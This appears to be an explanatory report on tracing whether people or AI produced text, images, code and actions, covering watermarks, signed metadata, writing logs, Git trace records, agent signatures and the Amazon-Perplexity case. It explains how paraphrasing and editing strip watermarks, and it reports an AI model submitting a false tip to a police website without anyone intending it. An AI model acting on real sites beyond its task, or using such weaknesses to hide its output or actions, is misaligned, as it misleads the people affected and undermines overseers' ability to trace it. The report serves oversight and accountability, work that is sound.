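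The experiments trained models on a mix of human text and the output of earlier models, over nine rounds. Training on all of this text made the models worse, while using a detector to weight the selection of text prevented collapse in every setting. The gains were mostly modest. Final perplexity was between 1.5% and 7.5% lower than with training on all of the text in 11 of 12 comparisons, and 26% lower in the twelfth. The detector was 95% accurate on familiar kinds of text and 86% accurate on unfamiliar ones, so even an imperfect detector was good enough to prevent collapse.

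When human and synthetic text were equally common, the method beat a perfect filter that kept only the human text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful, but their method also drew more training texts than the human set contained, and the extra training could account for some of the advantage.

These experiments used models with 117 million and 360 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The unfiltered models' output also became easier to detect as it deteriorated. Text written by a good chatbot and then edited by a person would be a harder test.

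### Whether quality matters more than source

Many developers now generate training data on purpose, which suggests that machine text is not always harmful. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a framework for generating such data, cites several studies of the practice. In one of them, *Rephrasing the Web*, researchers had a model rewrite messy web pages in a cleaner style and trained new models on both the originals and the rewrites. Training was about three times faster than with the originals alone.

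A later study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, found more mixed results. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, but a mixture of about one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text could speed up training five to ten times. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch did worse, and the results showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. This fits the idea that machine text is safest when it stays close to something a person wrote.

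Whether training data has been checked can also matter more than where it came from. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates many candidate questions, selects some, has a strong labeller supply verified answers, and adds the results to the existing data. If the answers are correct, it probably makes little difference whether a person wrote them.

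This is a good argument against discarding text merely because a machine wrote it, at least when the text is used to teach facts and skills. It is weaker for data meant to record what people think. It also assumes that someone can judge quality from the content, which subliminal learning puts in doubt.

The experiments also depended on knowing which text was synthetic. A developer who now mixes one-third synthetic text with two-thirds web text will also get some machine-written text in the web portion. If a third of that portion contains AI writing, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for English pages, about 55% of the mixture will be at least partly synthetic.

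## Watermarks, signed metadata and writing logs

Filtering web text would be easier if every generator marked its output as it was produced. Several large providers now do this, partly because EU law has required it since August 2026. Many image files also carry signed records of their origin, and some writing tools log what the writer did. Such evidence can resolve cases that a detector can't, but it is easily lost or misread.

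### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that adds a few steps each time the model chooses a token:

1. The software computes a number from the previous token, using a secret key.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It slightly raises the scores of the green tokens.
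4. The model chooses a token as usual, and so picks green ones more often than it otherwise would.

Anyone with the key can later recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A person who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The test measures the excess:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In one of the paper's examples, γ is 0.25 and the passage has 36 tokens, so chance predicts 9 green ones. The passage has 28. The excess of 19, divided by a standard deviation of 2.6, gives a z of about 7.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion. (They use an approximation that is too generous for such a short passage. An exact calculation gives about 1 in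 20 billion, which is still negligible.)

They suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 human texts in 100,000. The false positive rate depends on the random lists rather than the writer's style, so someone writing in a second language has no obvious reason to use more green tokens than anyone else. This is an advantage over detectors that judge style.

Repetition can distort the calculation. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the full name 30 times will contain 30 green tokens from the name alone. A detector can avoid this by counting each repeated phrase only once.

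### Why short and edited text carries little signal

Suppose someone replaces every third token in the 36-token passage. Those 12 tokens are green only by chance, and so are the 12 tokens right after them, because each green list depends on the token before it. Only the remaining 12 still carry the watermark. The expected number of green tokens drops from 28 to about 15, and z drops to 2.4, well below the threshold.

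A passage ten times as long, edited in the same way, would have a z of about 7.7, because the excess grows in proportion to the length while chance variation grows only with the square root of the length. A watermark can therefore remain detectable in a heavily edited report but not in a lightly edited paragraph.

Predictable text is also hard to mark. After "Barack", a model will nearly always write "Obama", whichever list "Obama" is on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token passages at their strict threshold, and most of the misses were predictable text, including passages that the model had memorised from human writing. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, note that the next word tends to be more predictable in more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can make it more predictable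 still. Text from current chatbots is therefore probably harder to watermark than text from the small, pre-ChatGPT model that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested.

### SynthID-Text and its error rates

Dathathri and colleagues describe SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024. It chooses each token through a tournament instead of raising the scores of favoured tokens. The model first draws several candidates, say eight, using its ordinary probabilities. The secret key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random. The winners are paired again and compared using new scores, until one candidate is left and becomes the next token. The researchers generally used 30 rounds.

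The detector checks a text by recalculating each token's score and averaging the scores. The average should be about 0.5 for ordinary text and slightly higher for watermarked text. In the version Google uses, the watermark does not change how likely each token is to appear, when averaged over all the random scores the key could produce. It should therefore not make any single answer worse.

The largest published test of the live system supports that claim. Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark, and the rates of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%. This test measured the quality of the responses, not the accuracy of the detector. To measure accuracy, Dathathri and colleagues used small open models, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. They also allowed the detector to give no verdict in uncertain cases.

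*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found fairly low detection rates. OpenAI has published higher rates for its own watermark, textGrain, which it is adding to ChatGPT's text in the EU. The table shows both sets of results, all at a false positive rate of about 1%.

| Watermark and text | Share detected |
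|---|---|
| SynthID-Text (public version), 200 tokens of prose | 39% |
| SynthID-Text (public version), 400 tokens of prose | 56–59% |
| textGrain, 200 tokens on psychology | about 80% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens on psychology | about 95% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens, unedited | about 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of words replaced | 17% |
| textGrain, varied topics, Spanish | 69.0% |
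| textGrain, varied topics, Romanian | 42.2% |

The psychology rates come from Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex*, the editing test from Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, and the language figures from OpenAI's help page. Psychology seems to be a favourable subject, as Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* mentions much lower rates for mathematics and recipes. Spanish had the highest rate of all 24 official EU languages, which include English. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark where detection is weak. The table can't be used to rank the two watermarks because the models and prompts differed.

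SynthID-Text's design helps explain the steep fall after editing. Each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, so changing one token can spoil five scores. If someone changes 10% of the tokens at random, about 59% of the scores remain intact (0.9⁵). If they change 25%, only about 24% do.

Paraphrasing is even more damaging. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested SynthID-Text in an open toolkit and found that paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which it had been detectable. Longer texts may make detection easier here too. In other tests, researchers could still detect a green-list watermark after people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, but they needed about 800 tokens on average.

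In the same forensic test, the detector had a false positive rate of 5.4% and returned "uncertain" 80% of the time. One of the texts it wrongly flagged was a standard sentence for typing practice. The test did not use Google's own set-up, so Gemini's detector may do much better. But the result does show that achieving the low theoretical error rate depends on careful calibration. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, avoids SynthID-Text's trained detector because that detector has no guaranteed false positive rate. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company using a text watermark has published how it calibrated its detector.

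*Watermarking* (2026) points out that a confidence interval for a benchmark's average error rate is not a guarantee about the next item. Someone accused on the basis of one text would want to know the error rate for texts like theirs, which even a published average would not show.

### What a detected watermark means

Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. It marks only the words Claude chooses. A translation by Claude therefore carries a watermark throughout, although the EU's guidelines exempt translations from marking. Human writing that Claude has only proofread may contain too few words chosen by Claude for the watermark to be detected.

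A text watermark is evidence about the origin of the wording but not of the ideas, which makes it much less useful to a developer who is paying for human judgement.

Such a developer would also struggle to access a detector. Anthropic offers watermark detection to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI restricts its text detector to research, academic and similar institutions. A company checking its contractors doesn't clearly qualify for either.

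Each provider also has its own key, so the company would need a separate detector for each. If it ran five detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of human answers, and their mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag nearly 5% of human answers in total.

Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing that identifies the user. Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders can't confirm this. A provider could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by which key matched. They have no evidence that any provider does so, but they say only an independent audit could rule it out.

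### What a signature covers

Files such as photographs can carry a fuller record. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies usually call the records Content Credentials. When a camera or program saves a file, it records statements about the file, such as which tool created it, what edits the tool made and which earlier files went into it. The camera or program also adds a cryptographic fingerprint of the content and signs the whole record with a private key.

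The signature normally belongs to the company that makes the camera or software, not to the person using it. Anyone can check it against the company's certificate. If someone has since altered the image or the statements, the fingerprints no longer match and the check fails. A valid signature also shows that a particular company's product issued this record for this file.

As Schnell notes, it doesn't show that the recorded history is true or complete. Suppose someone generates a picture with AI, displays it on a good screen and photographs the screen with a camera that signs its files. The camera correctly records that it took a photograph. Or they could take a screenshot of the picture and open it in an editing program, which records that it opened, cropped and saved a file. In both cases the record is accurate but omits the AI generator.

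Records also disappear by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of format as causes. OpenAI therefore also adds Google's SynthID watermark to its images. The watermark is more likely than the record to survive a screenshot but carries less information.

### Source types and Meta's "Made with AI" label

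A signed record can state how a file came about using standard categories from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media. Five of its "digital source types" matter most here:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Digital capture | A photograph or recording of a real scene |
| Human-edited media | Something a person corrected or enhanced with non-generative tools |
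| Edited using generative AI | Existing media that a generative model altered, for example by filling in part of a picture |
| Composite including generative AI elements | A combination of several elements, at least one of them synthetic |
| Created using generative AI | Something an AI model produced |

These categories are more informative than "human" or "machine", but they don't show how large an edit was. A photo belongs in the third row whether the photographer used a generative tool to remove a speck of dust or to add a crowd.

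A platform can misread an accurate record, as Meta did in 2024. That May it began labelling images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI" when it found industry-standard AI signals in the file. Photographers, including former White House photographer Pete Souza, soon complained that the label was appearing on their real photographs. Meta explained that editing programs had added the signals after minor changes, such as retouching with an AI tool.

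The signals correctly showed that a generative AI tool had changed something in the files, but Meta mistakenly treated this as meaning that AI had made them. In effect, it applied the strictest labelling rule, under which any AI contribution counts, and described the result in words that most people reserve for wholly synthetic images.

In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation. The new wording is hard to call false, but mainly because it is so vague. In September Meta moved the label into a menu for images that AI had only edited, and kept it visible on those that AI had generated. The September change seems the better fix, because it uses a distinction that the metadata already contained.

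### Whether platforms keep and display the marks

A mark helps the public only if it survives the upload and the platform shows it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credentials attached, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

One video is too small a sample to estimate a failure rate. That year, *Indicator*, a publication about online deception, audited 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found that the platforms had labelled only about 30% of them. Both tests came before the EU's marking duties took effect, so platforms may have improved since. But at those rates, viewers could infer very little about a picture's origin from the absence of a label.

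### What writing logs add

Watermarks and most signed records concern the machine's contribution, but a writing log can also cover the person's. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing platform that records typing, deletions, pastes, requests to a built-in AI assistant and the moments when the writer leaves the page. Whoever sets the task can forbid AI, allow it only for polishing or allow it fully. At the end, the platform issues a signed certificate with the rules, the log and a replay of the writing process.

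For mixed writing, this is far better evidence than the finished text. Take the earlier 400-word answer, which a chatbot drafted from the writer's points and the writer then half rewrote. If all of that happened inside Humanly, a reviewer could see the request, the draft and each replacement. They could calculate the AI share at any threshold, and could probably tell who supplied the main points. A detector working from the text would have to guess at all of this. (In a quick manual check, Zhu and colleagues had GPTZero's own writing assistant produce a text, and GPTZero's scanner then rated it human.)

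Someone could have an AI agent operate the editor, so Humanly also includes a program that uses the rhythm of keystrokes and the pattern of edits to detect whether a person is typing. In a test on 37 sessions, it flagged as machine-operated 17 of the 20 sessions by an agent and none of the 17 by people. This is promising, but 17 human sessions are too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 16%.

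A writing log also can't solve the problem of copying by hand, because it will correctly show a person typing. The platform records that the writer left the page but not what they looked at, and it has no record of a draft read from a phone. Copying might look unusually smooth, with few pauses or revisions, but Zhu and colleagues tested their program only on agents. A determined copyist could also add pauses and corrections.

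Treating such a log as proof of authorship would repeat Meta's mistake in the opposite direction. The log correctly records that a person typed the words, but this doesn't show that the person composed them. Zhu and colleagues describe the certificate as support for a review, not as a verdict.

The log also reduces the writer's privacy, because it contains their abandoned sentences, their working rhythm and every question they put to the assistant. In a survey with 30 people in each role, those who inspected certificates rated the system's fairness and trustworthiness at 4.36 out of 5. The writers rated their side of the system at 3.73, and some were uneasy about such detailed recording. The two groups answered different questions, but it makes sense that people like the system less when it records them.

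Zhu and colleagues recommend telling writers what the platform records, who can see it and how long it keeps the data. An employer could also limit the intrusion by looking only at a summary unless there is a dispute. But a worker who must accept recording to get the job has little choice, however clear the notice is.

### Why a missing mark shows so little

Suppose a company has 1,000 answers of about 200 tokens each, 800 written by people and 200 by a chatbot that watermarks its text. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, the public version of SynthID-Text had a detection rate of 39% and a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, the detector would flag 78 of the chatbot's answers and 8 of the human ones as watermarked.

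Detecting a watermark in an answer raises the probability that the chatbot wrote it from 20% to 91%. Finding none lowers the probability only to 13%, because the detector also finds no watermark in 122 of the chatbot's answers. If half of the chatbot answers instead came from a model with no watermark, finding none would lower the probability only to about 17%.

Models without a watermark are easy to find. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models, which people can run on their own computers. OpenAI adds textGrain by default only in the EU, and customers elsewhere who use its models through their own software must switch it on. Some older Claude models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that unmarked text may still be AI-generated.

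If every provider marked its output and the marks survived editing, a missing mark would be decent evidence that no chatbot had supplied the wording. It still wouldn't show that the ideas were the writer's own, because a person can restate a machine's argument in their own words.

A detected mark isn't conclusive either. If the chatbot had written only 20 of the 1,000 answers, most of the flags would be wrong, as with any detector when what it looks for is rare. The company could use a much stricter threshold, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did, but it would then miss more machine text. People can also forge some watermarks, a problem Dathathri and colleagues list as unsolved.

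An alternative is to mark human work, using cameras that sign their photographs and writing tools that issue certificates. This can help honest people answer a false accusation. But showing that no machine was involved requires evidence about every step, including those away from the camera or keyboard, while a trace from a single step can be enough to show that one was. Supervised writing in a room without other devices comes closest to providing this evidence. It is practical for an exam or a small test set, but hardly for millions of ratings that people produce at home.

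## Recording whether a person or an AI agent acted

A text's wording or a watermark may show whether a person or a machine wrote it, but most actions leave no similar clues. A suspended account looks the same whether a manager or an AI agent suspended it, so the evidence has to come from a log. Agents usually work through people's accounts, so the log contains the person's name even when the agent acted.

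In the earlier invoice example, a manager approved an agent's plan without reading it, and the agent suspended four customers' accounts. If the agent was signed in as the manager, the billing system would record that the manager suspended them. A customer who complained would want to know what executed the suspension, who instructed it and who reviewed it, but a log with a single "user" field can't record all three. In this case, the agent executed the suspension, the manager had only asked it to collect overdue invoices, and nobody meaningfully reviewed the plan.

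Software developers have gone furthest in recording these things separately, probably because they already keep detailed histories of who changed what.

### Tracing lines of code to an AI conversation

Most developers keep these histories with a program called Git. It saves each set of changes as a "commit", with the name of the person who made it. Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed a given line. But as the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) points out, the command can't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change. When an agent writes code on a developer's computer, the commit normally carries the developer's name.

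Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for recording the missing information, which the maker of the Cursor code editor published in January 2026. It has four categories:

- human, for code that a developer wrote directly
- AI, for code that an AI generated
- mixed, for AI code that a person edited or human code that an AI edited
- unknown, for code whose origin nobody can determine

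A trace record lists the files that changed, the AI conversations that produced code in each file, and the ranges of lines that came from each conversation. For example, a record might attribute lines 42 to 67 of a file to one conversation with a particular Claude model. It can also link to the conversation, so a reviewer with access could read what the developer asked for. This makes the record useful evidence of who instructed the change as well as what wrote it.

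To find the origin of a line later, a developer would:

1. use "blame" to find the commit that last changed the line
2. look up the trace record for that commit and file
3. find the range that contains the line, using the line numbers as they were at that commit

This works well until someone edits the code. Suppose an agent wrote line 50 and a developer later renames one variable in it. "Blame" now leads to the developer's commit, and unless the tool tracked the line's earlier history, the line will appear to be human-written. A program that re-indents the whole file could have the same effect on every line. A tool could label such lines "mixed", but the specification doesn't explain how to identify them.

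An Agent Trace record can include a fingerprint of each range of code, calculated from its content, so that a tool can recognise the range if it moves elsewhere in the project. But the fingerprint no longer matches once someone changes the code.

Developers often "rebase" their work, which means replaying their commits on top of a newer version of the project. Git gives each replayed commit a new identifier, so the old trace records point to commits that are no longer in the history. Cursor notes that Jujutsu, a newer alternative to Git, has identifiers that survive rebasing. For Git, the specification lets tool builders decide how to handle rebases and merges and where to store the records.

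Agents also write code indirectly, by writing a script that changes the files. Cursor says such code should still count as the agent's, and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs. This seems sensible, provided nobody else edits the files in the meantime.

The specification requires little. A valid record can omit the contributor's category, which is its main purpose to record. It can also omit the commit's identifier, although the line numbers mean very little without it. There is no standard field for a reviewer or a signature, and without a signature, anyone who can edit the records could change "AI" to "human". Such gaps are normal in a version 0.1, but a company that wanted to rely on the records would have to fill them itself.

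The "mixed" category also combines agent code that a developer corrected with developer code that an agent changed. Many people would want to separate these, because a developer who corrects an agent's code has at least looked at it, whereas an agent may introduce something the developer never saw.

Code with no trace record may have been written by a person, or by a tool that doesn't make such records. In April 2026, Thoughtworks found early signs that trace records were being adopted, with support from coding tools such as Cline and OpenCode. Until nearly all tools support them, developers should treat unrecorded code as "unknown".

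### Tags that name an AI tool

A simpler method is to add a line to the commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which is Anthropic's convention. Morrison (2026), in *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, objects that nobody can verify this line because any developer can paste it in. People can also type any name into the older "Signed-off-by" tag, which concerns the right to contribute the code, not who wrote it.

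A tag is also much less precise than a trace record, because it applies to the whole commit. A commit gets the same tag whether the agent fixed one typo or wrote 2,000 lines.

Morrison proposes three tags to replace the single one:

| Tag | Whom or what it names | Can it sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Acted-By | A person or organisation | Yes, with its own key |
| Executed-By | An automated agent with delegated authority | Yes, with a limited key |
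| Drafted-With | An AI model or tool | No |

If a developer sent an agent to fix a bug and the agent used two models, the commit would carry one Acted-By tag, one Executed-By tag and two Drafted-With tags. Software that checks the tags would reject a commit that named a model under Acted-By. The proposal is one individual's work and has not been endorsed by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. But it is right to record the person, the agent and the model separately.

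A person can optionally back up the Acted-By tag with a signature. According to Morrison, the signature shows only that someone holding the person's key vouched for the content at the time of signing. It doesn't show that the person wrote the code, reviewed it or had authorised the agent to make the change. A missing Drafted-With tag isn't evidence that no AI was involved, since a developer can leave it out. A developer can also add a false Drafted-With tag to code they wrote by hand. The signature would then make it possible to hold somebody responsible for the false tag, but would not reveal that it was false.

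Another weakness is that the signature covers a fingerprint of the project's files but not the commit message, which contains the tags. Someone could therefore delete a Drafted-With tag afterwards and the signature would still be valid, unless the project also used an outside log, which the proposal makes optional. Morrison chose to sign the files so that signatures would survive a rebase, but they will usually fail if the newer version includes other people's changes, because the fingerprint covers every file in the project.

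Tags can also disappear by accident. Many teams "squash" a series of commits into one before adding it to the main project. If the software that does this fails to copy the tags, the combined commit may appear to have one contributor when it had several.

Public counts of AI-written code depend on such signals. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found 225.8 million commits and pull requests (proposed changes) on public GitHub pages that it could attribute to coding agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. That figure is not a reliable estimate of Claude Code's share of the AI code there, because a tool that consistently tags its work will be over-represented and the units differ between tools. Amplifying counts pull requests for OpenAI's Codex, but for Replit's agent it counts a checkpoint that the software saves after every prompt.

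### How much code AI writes

AI companies often state what share of their own code AI writes, and the figure depends a lot on what they count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase (accepted by developers into the shared project) as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have also said 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

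The gap was apparently much wider in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had claimed that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that the share of merged lines was about 50% across the company, though some teams had reached 90%. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included any code that was at all useful, such as scripts that someone ran once. These are rough estimates, based partly on private conversations with employees.

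An example shows how one project can produce such different figures. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines of code in ten commits in one week. An agent wrote 500 of the lines, people typed 200, and software without AI generated the other 300. Eight of the commits carry an AI tag. The agent also wrote 4,000 lines of scripts that the team ran once and threw away.

| What the team counts | Calculation | AI share |
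|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 500 ÷ 1,000 | 50% |
| Merged lines, leaving out those from ordinary software | 500 ÷ 700 | 71% |
| Commits with an AI tag | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| All lines, including the discarded scripts | 4,500 ÷ 5,000 | 90% |

All four figures are correct. The first is closest to Anthropic's 80%, the share of merged lines that its system can attribute to Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that the system has gaps and that other software generated some of the remaining lines, so people there probably typed well under 20% of the merged code.

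Another method is to ask developers. The software company DX does this every quarter at more than 500 organisations, and its *AI-generated merged code holds steady at 30%* puts the average share at 30% for early 2026. The figure is based on developers' estimates, and few of them will have counted. It is also an average over ordinary companies, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January that AI wrote 100% of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*), but he is only one engineer and has an obvious reason to use the product as much as possible.

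None of these figures measures who decided what the code should do. Anthropic says its engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves. An overseer could therefore learn more from the prompts and reviews than from the share of lines written by AI.

The label "reviewed" is also becoming ambiguous, because it no longer implies that a person looked at the code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can be merged. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so the automated review is worth having. Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck, which puts pressure on people to approve code quickly.

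### How an agent can identify itself to a website

A company can make its developers keep trace records, but a website has much less control over its visitors. To identify them, it traditionally relies on the "user-agent string", a line of text in which a browser or other program gives its name. The string is easy to fake, so an agent can identify itself as an ordinary browser, and a malicious program can identify itself as a respectable agent.

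Web Bot Auth, a scheme that engineers have been developing through the IETF, uses cryptographic signatures to deal with the second problem:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other on its website.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires.
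3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

OpenAI adopted this method for its ChatGPT agent in 2025. A valid signature is good evidence that the request came from OpenAI's agent, because an impostor would need the private key. The expiry time and the site's name make it hard to copy a signature from one request and use it elsewhere.

The signature doesn't establish which person sent the agent or what that person asked it to do. Morrison similarly points out that when an agent signs code, the signature shows that someone used a key, but not that they stayed within their authority. A website operator who wants to check an agent's authority needs a separate record of it.

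Signatures are also harder to use with an agent that runs inside the user's own browser. If the private key is on the user's computer, the user may be able to extract it and sign other things. An unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent that did not sign, so signatures, like watermarks, make only the honest agents easy to recognise.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Some companies have good commercial reasons not to identify their agents. The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says that before Comet's release Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

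Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October that Perplexity was "intentionally evading" identification and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (a US law against hacking) and a similar Californian law.

In March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction banning Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from Amazon while the case continues. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. In that finding, the judge treated Perplexity as the party gaining access.

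The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed and lifted the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the court held that the users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, that they did so from their own computers, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent.

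This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility under a law that applies to people and companies, but it doesn't settle what a log should contain. Amazon could accept that its customer accessed the store and still want to know whether software chose the product and clicked "buy". A log entry with only the customer's name would match the court's answer but omit the software's involvement, which Amazon was trying to discover.

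The court said it was not creating a general legal regime for agents, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, thinks the opinion gives courts reason to look more closely at what the company behind an agent does to help. If the company helps enough, it could count as the one that acted, but nobody has yet defined how much is enough. The same purchase might then count as the user's or the company's depending on technical details that neither the user nor the website can see.

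On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

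In the latest ruling, at the start of December, a federal judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on users acting through their own computers, so where the assistant's software runs on each kind of device may matter. No court has yet made a final decision on who acted.

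Amazon has blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Yet customers who sent Muse to the store began seeing a message about an "unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon evidently had some other way to recognise it. It is much harder to tell from outside how reliable that method is or how often it blocks a person by mistake.

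If websites block agents that identify themselves, companies will be tempted to make their agents look like people. Websites would get more accurate labels if they did not automatically block every agent labelled as one. But they would then have to accept some agents they would rather keep out. Amazon, for example, has legitimate worries about security, as well as commercial reasons for wanting people to browse its pages.

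### A false tip that took two months to come to light

An agent can also act on a website when nobody meant it to. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which also describes other unintended actions Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

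The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But "spam" is a judgement about usefulness, and a person could have sent the same tip. A plausible tip might have taken up an investigator's time, and the investigator would have had no obvious reason to ask whether a machine had sent it.

Anthropic was in a much better position than the police to recognise the action because it was running the model, but it still took two months. This suggests that having records is not enough unless a person or program checks them soon enough for the answer to be useful. Naming whoever started the work as the person who instructed the tip would also be misleading, because starting the model is very different from asking it to send false information to the police.

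### A public database with a field for automation

The EU already collects this kind of label on a large scale. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict something a user posted. Most platforms must also send those reasons to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. In each entry, the platform states whether it found the content by automated means and whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

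Recording detection and decision separately is better than using a single label. If a program finds a post and a moderator removes it, the entry can record both facts.

"Partially automated" is still broad. It could cover both a moderator who studies a post that a program put at the top of a queue and one who accepts the program's recommendation within a second. The European court cases about credit scores and drivers' accounts depended on this sort of difference. Two platforms with the same procedure might also choose different categories, since one could regard the moderator's click as the decision and the other as a formality.

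Platforms fill in the fields themselves. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, compared 353 million entries from the eight largest social media platforms, covering the database's first 100 days, with the platforms' own transparency reports. A notable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The comparison included automation but covered much more, so it doesn't give an error rate for that field. To determine which of two conflicting statements was right, an auditor would need the platform's internal logs.

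### What a log entry would need

The billing system in the invoice example could record far more than the manager's name without becoming unmanageable:

| Question | Entry that tells an investigator little | More useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| What executed the suspension? | The manager's account | The agent's own account, with the model and version |
| Who instructed it? | Nothing | The manager's original request, and what the agent had permission to do |
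| Who reviewed it? | "Approved" | The reviewer's name, what was on the screen, when they opened it and what they changed |

The simplest improvement is to give the agent its own account, linked to the manager's. The company can then see which actions were the agent's, and can suspend the agent without locking out the manager. This only works if people can't sign in as the agent. Otherwise an employee could do something embarrassing from the agent's account and blame the software.

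Shared accounts already let people blame an AI agent for their own actions. A manager who suspended a customer out of spite could claim that the agent did it, and a log with only the manager's name would not help anyone refute the claim. A company that looks only for agents' actions recorded as human will therefore miss human actions attributed to agents.

The entry about instructions should keep the request as the manager wrote it, because a summary by the agent might make the agent's own choices look like the manager's. The company needs to store the permission separately, because the manager might have asked for something they had no authority to order, or the agent might have been allowed to send emails but not to suspend anyone.

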